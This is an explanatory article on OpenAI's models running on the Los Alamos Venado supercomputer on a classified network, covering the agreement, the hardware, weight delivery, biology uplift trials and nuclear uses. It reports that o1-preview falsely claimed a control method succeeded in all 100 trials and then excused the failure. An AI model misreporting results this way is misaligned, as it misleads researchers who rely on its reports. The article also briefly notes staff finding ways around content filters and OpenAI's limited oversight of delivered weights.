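# OpenAI's 2025 agreement to run its reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos

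## The laboratories, the supercomputer and the agreement

On 30 January 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced an agreement to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. All three laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile. On 28 August 2025 NNSA (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's models on a classified network, which holds secret information, has no connection to the internet and admits only cleared users. Much of the work there is secret, so outsiders have to rely on the two sides' announcements, which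 differ slightly.

Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive in a warhead. Sandia engineers most of the parts around it, such as the systems that arm and fire the weapon. All three laboratories also do work unrelated to weapons. *SandiaAI chat*, a Sandia National Laboratories news release about an internal chatbot, lists Sandia's responsibilities as nuclear deterrence, global security, defense, energy technologies and economic competitiveness. The laboratories do not decide whether to use the weapons. A government decides on, orders and carries out a nuclear strike through the people, procedures and systems known as nuclear command and control. Neither side of the agreement mentioned nuclear command and control in January 2025.

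In 1992 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons by exploding them, and the laboratories had to find other ways to judge whether aging warheads would still work. This work, called stockpile stewardship, uses simulation, experiments and old test data to keep the weapons safe and working. It is a large part of why these laboratories own some of the biggest computers in the world. The three laboratories already shared one of them, Livermore's El Capitan, which helps keep the deterrent reliable and also runs simulations for Los Alamos and Sandia, according to SlashGear's *The Top Supercomputer In The World Is Also The Largest*.

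A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's first reasoning models were the o-series, which began with o1 in 2024 and continued with o3 in 2025. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. OpenAI normally keeps the weights of its leading models on servers that it or a cloud partner controls, and customers send their questions there over the internet. A computer on a classified network can't reach those servers, so the agreement was to put a model on Venado rather than to sell accounts.

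### Venado

Venado opened on 15 April 2024. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper "superchips", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024). Each one joins an ordinary processor to a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The machine also has 920 Grace CPU superchips, each with 144 processor cores and no graphics processor. Jim Lujan, who managed the laboratory's high-performance computing program, explained the plan for this mixture before the machine was built, in The Next Platform's *Opening Up The Future “Venado” Grace-Hopper Supercomputer At Los Alamos*. He said that about a fifth of the computing should come from ordinary processors alone, so that researchers could keep working on that kind of hardware too.

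Venado's speed depends on how it is measured. The TOP500 list, the usual ranking, scores supercomputers on Linpack, a test that solves a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Venado scored 98.51 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second), which ranked it 11th in the world in June 2024, 13th that November, 19th in June 2025 and 26th in June 2026 (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). Its rank fell because newer machines overtook it, while its score stayed the same. El Capitan, second on the June 2026 list, scored about 18 times as much.

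Press coverage often gives a far larger number, 10 exaflops (10,000 petaflops), which dates from the partners' first announcement of the machine in May 2022. Los Alamos did not confirm that figure at the opening, as Data Center Dynamics noted in *Los Alamos National Laboratory unveils new Venado supercomputer*. Nvidia confirmed to The Next Platform that it refers to 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips zeros and the rating counts the skipped operations as done. Divided among the 2,560 chips, it comes to about 3.9 petaflops each, roughly Nvidia's peak rating for a Hopper chip in that mode.

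The two figures differ by a factor of a hundred, and each is fair for a different kind of work. Physics simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, which is too few for most simulations but often enough for running a trained language model. The larger figure is the better guide for running OpenAI's models, though it is a theoretical peak and real programs fall well short of it.

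Weapons work was among Venado's intended uses from early on, along with scientific research. OpenAI described the machine as designed for breakthroughs in fields such as materials science, renewable energy and astrophysics, the same three that Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, had named at the opening. This is a fair account of the first year or so, when, according to NNSA, researchers used the machine for work on materials, disease treatment and the resilience of the power grid. But Irene Qualters, then the Los Alamos associate director for simulation and computation, had told The Next Platform that the laboratory had in mind its computing program for managing nuclear weapons as well as climate, energy and global security. NNSA later wrote that "the plan was always to move the machine to a secure network", though Los Alamos did not mention any such move in its opening announcement.

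### Contacts before the agreement

By January 2025 the laboratories had been using OpenAI's models for some time. A team at Sandia National Laboratories began meeting in late October 2023, built a chatbot in 27 business days, tested it for six months and opened it to staff in May 2024. It was the first such tool at any site in the nuclear weapons complex. Sandia set up its own copy of the ChatGPT service in its own part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, rather than buying an ordinary license. Employees could ask sensitive but unclassified questions there without Microsoft or OpenAI receiving them. Sandia seems to have dealt mostly with Microsoft. Its security staff told Microsoft, for example, when they found ways around the content filters.

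On 10 July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced that it would work directly with OpenAI to study whether GPT-4o, then the company's newest general model, helps people carry out standard tasks in a biology laboratory. The study's purpose was safety, because a model that makes harmless laboratory work easier might also help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

The next contact came partly by luck. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, while Los Alamos staff were at a research meeting at the University of Michigan. The news disrupted the agenda, and by the next day the group had given itself until the following Wednesday to solve technical problems with the model. Almost twenty researchers each chose a worthwhile problem. *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* (Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues,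 2024) describes 16 of these problems, in fields from fusion energy to the geometry of color. It reports that nearly everyone found the model a real help, but cautions that this was a quick look and not a rigorous study. In January 2025 Jason Pruet, the paper's first author, welcomed the Venado agreement as director of the Los Alamos National Security AI Office.

According to the chronology in OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”*, researchers from Livermore and Los Alamos visited OpenAI on 30 October 2024 to discuss reasoning models, and OpenAI staff visited Livermore on 6 December to see its fusion laser. The chronology omits Sandia's chatbot, which fits the impression that Sandia had got it through Microsoft.

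On 28 January 2025, two days before the agreement, OpenAI unveiled ChatGPT Gov, a version for government agencies with extra security, as Semafor reported in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for US government agencies* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* named Los Alamos as an existing customer for ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for large organizations, and said OpenAI was considering an extension to the parts of Azure that Microsoft reserves for classified work. The agreement announced that week gave OpenAI a different route to classified users, through a computer the government already had.

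### What the two sides announced

OpenAI announced the agreement at a meeting in Washington attended by its chief executive Sam Altman, members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*. Los Alamos issued its own release the same day.

OpenAI and Los Alamos both said that OpenAI would supply an o-series model, that Los Alamos would run it on Venado, and that researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it. The other details came from only one of them. OpenAI promised "o1 or another o-series model", which left room for a newer one by the time of installation. It also named Microsoft, then its preferred supplier of computing, as a partner in the deployment, but did not explain what Microsoft would do on a machine that HPE had built and Los Alamos operates. Los Alamos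 National Laboratory (2025) did not mention Microsoft, but did disclose that Venado would move to a secure, classified network. OpenAI left this out, although it did refer to staff with security clearances.

OpenAI's and Los Alamos's releases do not make clear who signed the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that it had signed with "the U.S. National Laboratories", of which the Energy Department has 17, while Los Alamos described a partnership between itself and OpenAI. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for NNSA, so the other signatory could be Triad, NNSA or the department.

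Both releases contain the same six aims:

- speeding up the basic science behind US technological leadership
- finding new ways to treat and prevent disease
- improving cybersecurity and protecting the power grid
- making fuller use of natural resources and rebuilding the country's energy infrastructure
- detecting natural and man-made threats, such as biological and cyber threats, before they emerge
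- understanding the forces that govern the universe, from mathematics to high-energy physics

The six items are worded identically and differ only in order, so the two press offices presumably worked from one draft. OpenAI presented them as key ways the laboratories would use its models. Los Alamos National Laboratory made a weaker commitment, listing them under a headline about national security as examples of what such collaborations could accomplish.

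The larger difference concerns nuclear weapons. None of the six aims mentions them, but OpenAI discussed them in a separate paragraph. It wrote that the laboratories lead a program meant to reduce "the risk of nuclear war" and secure nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. OpenAI called this use "highly consequential" and said it would support the work, subject to a review of individual uses. Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote of "national security research" and threats to the nation, but the text of its release does not include the word "nuclear".

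Oddly, OpenAI was more explicit about nuclear weapons than the laboratory was. Perhaps a laboratory known for nuclear weapons does not need to say that its national security research includes them, while OpenAI had to explain itself to a public that knew it for a chatbot. But OpenAI's wording was also selective. It referred to reducing the risk of war and guarding nuclear material, which sounds like arms control and protection against theft. Neither release mentions stockpile stewardship, the central task of these three laboratories, and OpenAI's paragraph does not say that they design warheads.

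### The 15,000 scientists

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the national laboratories "host approximately 15,000 scientists", meaning the number who work there. News reports soon used the figure for the number who could get access to the models. The Albuquerque Journal's *Los Alamos National Laboratory to use OpenAI’s models for national security research* reported that up to 15,000 scientists "will have access to Venado" and the models on it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI partners with U.S. National Laboratories on scientific research, nuclear weapons security* more cautiously wrote that up to 15,000 "may be able to access" the o1 series.

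OpenAI promised neither. The sharing it described covers three laboratories, and the move to a classified network excludes anyone without a clearance, wherever they work. Neither release gives the number of people who would use the model. Sandia Lab News' *SandiaAI Chat* (2025) reports a figure of about the same size for a different tool, Sandia's unclassified chatbot, which had drawn more than 15,200 users by October 2025.

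### What the parties left unpublished

The text of the agreement does not appear to be public. The two releases give no price or duration and do not make clear whether OpenAI sold, lent or gave away the model. Los Alamos wrote of installing OpenAI's "latest o-series models". The plural may hint at later updates but is not a commitment to them.

Later announcements do not give a value for the Venado agreement. In December 2025 OpenAI and the Energy Department signed a memorandum of understanding, but OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) presents it as a framework for future agreements and mentions Venado only as work already under way. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) gives figures for the company's contribution to the Genesis Mission, the department's program for using AI in science, including $4 million of access to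 OpenAI's coding tool for about 2,000 researchers and $3 million of support for two large research campaigns. The same post mentions Venado but gives no figure for it.

The missing terms on data probably matter most. A classified network keeps OpenAI from monitoring the machine over the internet, but a contract would still have to settle whether cleared OpenAI staff may see what researchers ask, whether the laboratories may train the model further on secret material, and who would own the resulting weights. Sandia told the public who could see the questions its employees typed into an unclassified chatbot, but neither January 2025 release includes this information for Venado.

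## How the model was installed and is run on a classified computer

When a model runs on OpenAI's own servers, the company can record questions and answers (as far as its contract allows), block requests it considers dangerous, replace the model with a newer one, or close a customer's account.

Venado's classified users cannot send their questions to OpenAI's servers, because the questions would contain secrets. OpenAI therefore had to provide the model's weights and the software to load and run them. Once both are installed, Venado can run the model and answer questions without connecting to OpenAI.

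A person can carry the weights by hand. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running the model takes far more equipment. It writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and the chips read all or a large share of the weights each time, so the weights have to be in the chips' own fast memory. Each of Venado's graphics processors has 96 gigabytes of this memory, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026), a newsletter about a later machine. The trillion-weight model would need at least 11 of Venado's 2,560 graphics processors. Venado could in principle run many copies at once, and it may well need to, since a reasoning model's intermediate steps keep its chips busy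 for longer.

Installing the weights on Venado shifts control from OpenAI to the laboratory. Los Alamos decides who can log in and can record every question. OpenAI cannot monitor the model or switch it off from outside, and can update it only by making another delivery. The model keeps the refusals OpenAI trained into it unless someone retrains it. Companies also run separate filters around their models, but Venado has these only if someone installed them, and the 2025 announcements do not mention any.

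OpenAI's remaining means of oversight is its staff. In January 2025 the company promised to review individual uses and mentioned researchers with security clearances, who could look at work on the machine if the laboratory let them. It did not explain how the review would work or what would happen if it objected to a use. The laboratory has the model's weights, but reading them does not reveal what OpenAI trained the model on.

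### The delivery and the move

The public account of the delivery comes from Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Keating, who visited Los Alamos that January, wrote that OpenAI's representatives arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. The security makes sense because anyone with suitable hardware could run the model from those weights. OpenAI had released o3 to the public only the month before, so the laboratory received a current model instead of the older o1, the only model OpenAI had named in January 2025.

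The date when Venado joined the classified network is less clear. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory described the move as still to come. *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), dated 15 May, described the machine as about to take on national security work "as it moves to a classified network". But in the same article Mark Chadwick, the associate director responsible for simulation and computing, used the past tense, saying the move "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI". In its launch statement of 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3. Vox, however, puts the move in August and reports that the system served a wide range of scientific research until then.

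The laboratory's version is probably the better one. It was writing in May, while the move was under way, and "earlier this year" would be an odd way to describe something from the same month. Keating may have mistaken the launch date for the date of the move. Both accounts could also be partly right, if Venado changed networks in the spring and received permission to handle weapons data only in August. The dates affect how likely it is that scientists on unclassified projects ever used o3 on Venado, since they could have had it for up to three months by Vox's dates but a few weeks at most by the laboratory's.

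The August launch was the first official confirmation that the model was running. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, visited Los Alamos for it. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said this was the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind. NNSA (2025) published almost the same text as the laboratory that day, but wrote "o-series" instead of "o3".

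### What staff do with it

Users at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia type questions at their desktop computers, much as people do with ChatGPT, according to Vox. Its reporter, Keating, learned this from staff, who did not let him question the model himself. Gary Grider, Los Alamos's director for high-performance computing, told him that demand was overwhelming from the start and said, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

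That is one manager's impression, given without numbers, and "dependent" could mean that the model is very useful or only that people are in the habit of asking it. The rush is easy to believe, because staff had used chatbots for unclassified work since at least 2024, but those who work all day on secret material could not ask an unclassified tool about it.

The model uses its weights to answer a question but does not change them, so it does not learn from the exchange. The computer may still keep a log of the question and answer.

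Staff could also give the model documents by pasting them in or by using software that searches a collection and adds the relevant passages to the question. The model can then use secret reports that OpenAI never had, without any change to its weights. The difficulty is that a clearance does not entitle its holder to see every secret, so the search software has to fetch only what the person asking is allowed to read.

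Training the model further on secret data is a much bigger step, because it alters the weights. Models sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on, so the laboratory would have to guard the new weights as closely as the secret data, and OpenAI could not simply take them back to its own offices.

Of these three uses, only asking questions has clear public confirmation. As for searching documents, Keating wrote that the chatbot "now has access to some of the country's most sensitive scientific data" about nuclear weapons. But he presented this as a consequence of the move to the classified network, and a model can share a network with a database without being connected to it. Some of the data is not on any network, including nuclear data that the laboratory considers too sensitive for an accessible one and keeps on magnetic tapes in a robotic library, which Grider showed Keating.

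Vox describes the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests as "now training data for artificial intelligence" but does not identify the AI. It may not be OpenAI's, because Los Alamos also trains its own models. *When AI meets fusion* (Gibson, 2026) describes a Los Alamos physicist, Radha Bahukutumbi, who is training language models on problems in inertial confinement fusion, in which a fuel capsule is squeezed until its atoms fuse. Neither source shows that anyone has retrained o3 on secret data or that the agreement would permit it.

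### How much use, and of which model

In its August 2025 launch statement, Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote that OpenAI's models were in regular use for "hundreds of applications" across the national laboratories. That figure covers all of the laboratories and every way of accessing the models, including ordinary internet accounts, so it does not measure the work on Venado.

A later sign of growth is an article on Los Alamos National Laboratory's news page titled "Los Alamos and OpenAI mark one year of partnership". Its summary line reads "Laboratories report increased use of super intelligence models on Venado", but gives no number. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind, and does not mean that Venado now runs something smarter than people. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter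 explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The listing is undated, but its wording suggests the autumn of 2026, in which case the laboratory counted the year from the launch and not from the agreement.

The summary line also doesn't specify which model the staff now use. Both the launch statement and Keating's article name o3. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote only of "advanced reasoning models" on Venado, which might include a successor or might be loose wording. OpenAI has released much stronger models since o3, and its ordinary customers received them automatically. On Venado, someone would have to carry in and install new weights for each model, which would probably also need another security check. If nobody has done this, the staff working on some of the government's most sensitive problems have an older model than OpenAI's paying subscribers.

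### The research that lost its computer

Before OpenAI's model was installed, one team used Venado to train a model that predicts how and when materials break. Most AI models for such problems have fewer than a million parameters and need retraining for each new material. The team's largest had 3 billion and could handle five materials: steel, aluminum, tungsten, shale and a plastic-bonded explosive. The work was unclassified, though Los Alamos National Laboratory described fracture prediction as crucial to weapons as well as to energy. Another group used Venado to run tens of thousands of quantum calculations a day to train models of the forces between atoms. According to the laboratory, the group could produce a new model within 24 hours, whereas the calculations would otherwise have taken weeks.

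Vox reports that the move to the classified network cut off a number of ongoing research projects. Keating did not list them, so it is unclear whether these two were among them. Some work could continue on other computers. The fracture team, for instance, already ran most of its physics simulations on Chicoma, a Los Alamos computer reserved for open science, though it had relied on Venado to train the model. The laboratory had always planned to move Venado, but Chadwick's remark about the speed of AI suggests that it did so sooner than expected and before it had a replacement.

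Venado's replacement for open science has been slow to arrive. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory planned to install another AI machine, dedicated to basic science, in 2026. That October it announced two computers, Mission and Vision, both due in 2027 if Congress funded them (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Vision is for unclassified work and follows on from Venado. Mission will run only classified work and replace Crossroads, the laboratory's current machine for weapons simulations. By July 2026 the date for full deployment of the pair had become "2027 and 2028" (NNSA, 2026). The laboratory was expecting a single server for testing in the summer of 2026, not the start-up of both computers that Keating's article reported. Open science at Los Alamos will therefore have gone without a machine like Venado for about two years, possibly three.

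Classified users should get new equipment sooner, in a three-part system called Mission. The first part, Starlight, is built to run the most advanced AI models. In June 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory scheduled its delivery for November 2026. The other two parts are due in September 2027. Ranger is for the most complex weapons simulations, and Sandstone is for smaller simulations and for training AI models with more than 500 billion weights. The laboratory expects Mission to begin regular classified work in March 2028.

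Starlight consists of two racks, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). Its design links 72 graphics processors in each rack so that they can share memory. The laboratory expects each processor to deliver more than 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's. If so, Starlight's 144 processors would match the AI performance of about 1,700 of Venado's 2,560.

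The plans for Mission do not name OpenAI. Starlight could run OpenAI's models, another company's or the laboratory's own, and the agreement announced in January 2025 covered only Venado. The laboratory is buying Sandstone, a classified machine for training models of that size, so it evidently means to train large models on secret data, whether or not it starts from OpenAI's weights.

### The December 2025 memorandum

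OpenAI and the Department of Energy signed a memorandum of understanding on 18 December 2025 that sets up a way for them to share information, exchange technical expertise and discuss joint projects, with fusion energy as the example. OpenAI did not announce a newer model for Venado, a longer term or any rules on data alongside it, so the memorandum seems to have changed nothing in practice for Venado. It added a direct link between OpenAI and the department as a whole.

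The memorandum is part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The mission's stated aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade using AI. Vox called it a $320 million initiative in April 2026, while Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, gave a figure of $5 billion that July. The two figures probably cover different things. Horwath reported that Los Alamos and Sandia would lead 13 of the mission's projects, in areas such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Seven of the 26 challenges that the department set for the mission concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American.

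In October 2026, several firms, including OpenAI, Nvidia, AMD, Anthropic and Google, together pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Computing credits normally pay for time on a company's own servers, so they would be of no use on Venado.

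## What the models are used for, and what is known of the results

Neither OpenAI nor the laboratories appear to have published a scientific result that they credit to OpenAI's models on Venado. This is only weak evidence that the models have achieved little, because work on a classified network normally needs a security review before publication. Outsiders must therefore judge from results obtained with older models or on other computers, and from what a few managers have told reporters.

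### The civilian aims

The aims announced in January 2025 fall roughly into basic science and medicine, energy, and cybersecurity with the detection of threats.

Venado's best-known results in basic science are easy to mistake for OpenAI's, but they date from the machine's first year, before OpenAI delivered o3. They include models of the forces between atoms, which are not language models and which OpenAI had no part in. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, such a model can become erratic when it is given an arrangement of atoms unlike any in its training data, so Danny Perez's team developed software that finds gaps in the data and fills them without human help. One goal is to predict how the walls of a fusion reactor will behave. The laboratory also counted work on proteins that bind to DNA among the first year's successes. In another article from the laboratory, one of its researchers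 described a system planned around its own models as "a ChatGPT for science", which makes the confusion with OpenAI's work more likely.

Less is known about medical uses. Joshua Keating of Vox met Los Alamos chemists who use AI to design targeted radiation treatments for cancer, but he did not link their work to Venado. A classified machine would be awkward to use for research meant to be shared with other doctors and chemists.

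The closest published work on energy is a 2025 fusion paper, *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*. It describes a group of AI agents, based on leading reasoning models, that set up and run simulations of an imploding fuel capsule. The agents use the results to build a faster, approximate model of the physics, and they read the plots to decide what to try next. The system comes from Livermore, and the researchers run it on El Capitan, according to R&D World's *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design*, but it is much like what one would hope to see from o3 on Venado.

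Los Alamos has a similar tool, a free software package called URSA, in which agents plan simulations, run them and check the results. *Meet URSA* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026) reports that a prototype needed far fewer simulations than usual to find promising fusion designs, and that the same approach could help modernize the nuclear stockpile. The article gives no figures for the reduction and mentions neither OpenAI nor Venado. It also lists errors by the agents as a problem to solve before anyone relies on URSA where mistakes have serious consequences.

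All the public evidence on cybersecurity and threat detection comes from work done away from Venado: a set of puzzles, an experiment with bacteria and a one-day event. The puzzles were part of the September 2024 study of o1-preview, which is also the fullest account of how Los Alamos scientists did with a reasoning model before the agreement.

### The o1-preview study

The researchers graded their own results out of five for novelty, productivity, the quality of the solution, the model's strength as a colleague and the importance of having it. They rated the solution acceptable or better in 80% of the projects and strong or better in 40%, but generally gave modest marks for novelty. Most compared the model to a master's or doctoral student.

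The clearest success was in mathematics. To complete a proof, one researcher needed the average value of a complicated expression involving random directions in many dimensions. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not finish the calculation even with hints, while o1-preview solved it on the first attempt. Another project concerned the safety limits that prevent accidental chain reactions in nuclear facilities. The model did not find the statistical justification the researcher wanted, but one of its equations was close enough to suggest the idea, and the model then showed almost at once that the idea was correct.

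The model also took a few minutes to rewrite an old program to run on graphics processors. The new version gave the same answer 240 times faster, though much of that gain came from the processors, and the speedup was smaller for more complex programs. On the 23 cybersecurity puzzles, which came from an Energy Department training program, o1-preview did much better than GPT-4o, though Pruet and colleagues called the puzzles "toy problems".

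In the worst failure, a researcher gave o1-preview a problem from his doctoral work, which was how to steady an unstable system when the effect of the controls keeps reversing unpredictably. One of the model's answers included the claim that its method had worked in all 100 simulated trials. He ran the code himself, and the method failed completely. When he pointed this out, the model generated an explanation citing numerical errors and a new version of the method, which failed in the same way.

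The results of the fusion project are harder to judge. In about ten simulations, o1-preview's best designs produced roughly a tenth as many neutrons as designs from the early stages of the researcher's own statistical search, and at most about a hundredth as many as that search eventually reached. The model's explanations "sounded similar" to a professional designer's, but one got a physical effect exactly backwards. The researcher warned that someone with more expertise in AI than in physics could miss such mistakes. He was still "very impressed", and the study counts the project as a success.

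That verdict shows why the marks should be treated with some caution. Nobody outside the group checked them, and no one did the same tasks without the model for comparison. The figures for time saved, including a roughly thirtyfold speed-up in drafting a paper, are the researchers' own estimates. The mistakes also came from a 2024 preview model, which is weaker than o3. The time saved depended heavily on how quickly a person could check the answer, a finding that is more likely to hold for newer models.

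### The experiment with bacteria

In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory listed "effective guardrails against biological threats" among Venado's uses. The lab has not published any such work from Venado, but it and OpenAI had already studied the problem together elsewhere.

The team originally planned to measure how much GPT-4o helped experts with laboratory work, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but ended up testing beginners instead. In early trials, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features. They found it distracting, and its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. The team then switched to o1, which gave instructions in text.

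In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos employees to get the common bacterium *E. coli* to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. None of them had experience of this kind of laboratory work. Five could use o1 and the internet, and the other five only the internet. Everyone had two attempts, and a specialist helped those who got stuck.

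Three of the five people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. Laboratory analysis then confirmed proinsulin in samples from three people in the o1 group and two in the other group.

With groups this small, the difference could easily be luck. If o1 had no effect, dividing these ten people at random would still give the o1 group a first-attempt lead at least this large about one time in four. The paper states that the study was too small for a statistically significant result and describes the outcome only as consistent with AI raising people's skills.

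Los Alamos National Laboratory's publicity had been less careful five months earlier. Its *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) presented the findings as showing ways AI can raise a novice's skills. It also said the participants had produced and purified insulin, when they had made its precursor and had not purified it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those with AI tended to get further through the steps.

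The Los Alamos team's in-person observations may be more useful than its scores. Volunteers often had trouble applying the AI's advice to a particular piece of equipment. The team suggested that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. This might slow down a malicious beginner, but it would also hinder students.

### The AI Jam

The largest public trial of OpenAI's models at the laboratories took place on 28 February 2025, a month after the agreement. About 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore but not Sandia, spent a day using o3-mini and other reasoning models. OpenAI counted more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts, or about 13 prompts per scientist.

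The scientists tried the models on nuclear energy research, weather prediction, identifying bacteria for medicines and natural pesticides, protecting power grids from cyberattack, and nuclear forensics, which traces nuclear material to its source. OpenAI published the topics and totals but not how many answers were right.

Los Alamos National Laboratory published some of its scientists' impressions of the models. Russell Bent, an applied mathematician, used them to work on code for modeling how natural gas moves through pipelines, and compared the results with his earlier versions. Another scientist called the models a great way to learn a new field quickly, but added that "reliability of model output remains a concern". That concern is especially relevant to learning a new field, because newcomers are least able to notice a wrong answer.

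### The nuclear work

In its August 2025 launch statement, the laboratory named one nuclear use, studying how plutonium ages. The plutonium in a warhead slowly damages its own structure as it undergoes radioactive decay. Stockpile stewardship includes estimating how long the metal will last.

OpenAI's model could search old reports, write or correct simulation code, or suggest which experiment to do next, though it cannot measure plutonium itself. The laboratory has not disclosed which of these tasks the model does. In a statement, Teresa Robbins, then the acting head of NNSA, said the agency was using AI for tasks such as analyzing diagnostic data, designing better experiments and improving how its facilities run. She did not say which of them involved OpenAI.

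Gary Grider, the computing director, told Vox that staff can take a simulated weapon, "give it the disease that we want" and blow it up a thousand different ways. The disease is presumably a fault that age or rough treatment might cause. Physics programs, which the laboratories were running long before ChatGPT existed, calculate the explosions. A language model could prepare the runs, vary the faults and sort through the results. Grider may have been describing Venado as a whole, so his remark is not good evidence of what o3 contributes.

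The o1-preview study's finding about checking matters a great deal for weapons work. A programmer can often test code in minutes, but nobody can test a prediction about an aging warhead by exploding one. The laboratories can compare the prediction with records of past tests and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. A model would be most valuable on questions the old tests never covered, but its answers to those would also be the hardest to verify.

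Mike Lang, who by 2026 directed the laboratory's National Security AI Office, talked to Vox about using AI to change the weapons as well as maintain them. He said it might help find a high explosive that does not go off when dropped, or one that contains no toxic chemicals, and might make components cheaper, easier and safer to manufacture. The laboratory has not announced any explosive or component that came from OpenAI's models.

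### Four meanings of "nuclear security"

OpenAI called the laboratories' nuclear work "nuclear security", a term that can cover four different activities: stockpile stewardship, changing the components of weapons, securing nuclear materials and preventing the spread of weapons, and command and control. These affect the risk of war differently. OpenAI's words about reducing the risk of nuclear war referred to the laboratories' existing program, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* applied them to the partnership itself.

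Stewardship has the firmest public link to the Venado models, because of the laboratory's statement about plutonium. It affects the risk of war mainly through deterrence, since a country that expects American warheads to work has a reason not to attack. A better estimate of how plutonium ages would hardly strengthen that deterrence, because other governments presumably expect the warheads to work already. The better argument for stewardship is that good simulation makes nuclear tests less likely, which is a real benefit, though it falls well short of preventing a war. If the laboratories lost confidence in a warhead, a president might order a test explosion, and other nuclear powers might then resume their own tests.

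Lang's remarks are the only public link between the models and changes to weapon components, and he was talking about AI tools in general. A less sensitive explosive would mainly prevent accidents, such as a dropped weapon scattering plutonium. It could prevent a war only in the unlikely case that a government mistook an accident for an attack. If manufacturing became cheaper, a government could save the money or spend it on more warheads. Changing components also moves a weapon further from the designs that the United States tested before 1992, which makes the laboratories depend more on simulation and could eventually add to the pressure for a new test.

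The connection with war is clearest in work to secure nuclear materials and keep weapons from spreading to more countries, because it limits which countries could start a nuclear war and keeps terrorists from getting the material for a bomb. A model might help by reading inspection reports or matching seized material to its source. But little beyond OpenAI's original announcement publicly links this work to Venado. Scientists tried nuclear forensics at the AI Jam before o3 reached Venado, but neither side appears to have named a project of this kind on the machine since.

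There is no public sign that the Venado models are connected to the military's nuclear command and control systems, and the laboratories have no part in deciding on a strike. Bob Webster, then the Los Alamos deputy director for weapons and so not a neutral witness, told Vox that people "think we're building Skynet", the computer system that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, and that "that's not what's going on here at all". Of the four activities, command and control is where AI could change the risk of war most, because software could prevent a nuclear war by exposing a false alarm or start one by raising a false alarm.

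## Objections to the nuclear work, and the replies

OpenAI attached two safeguards to the nuclear work: a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. It did not specify who would carry out the review, or whether it would happen before or after a laboratory started a new use. Neither side appears to have disclosed any refusals. OpenAI may have approved every use, or the refusals may be secret.

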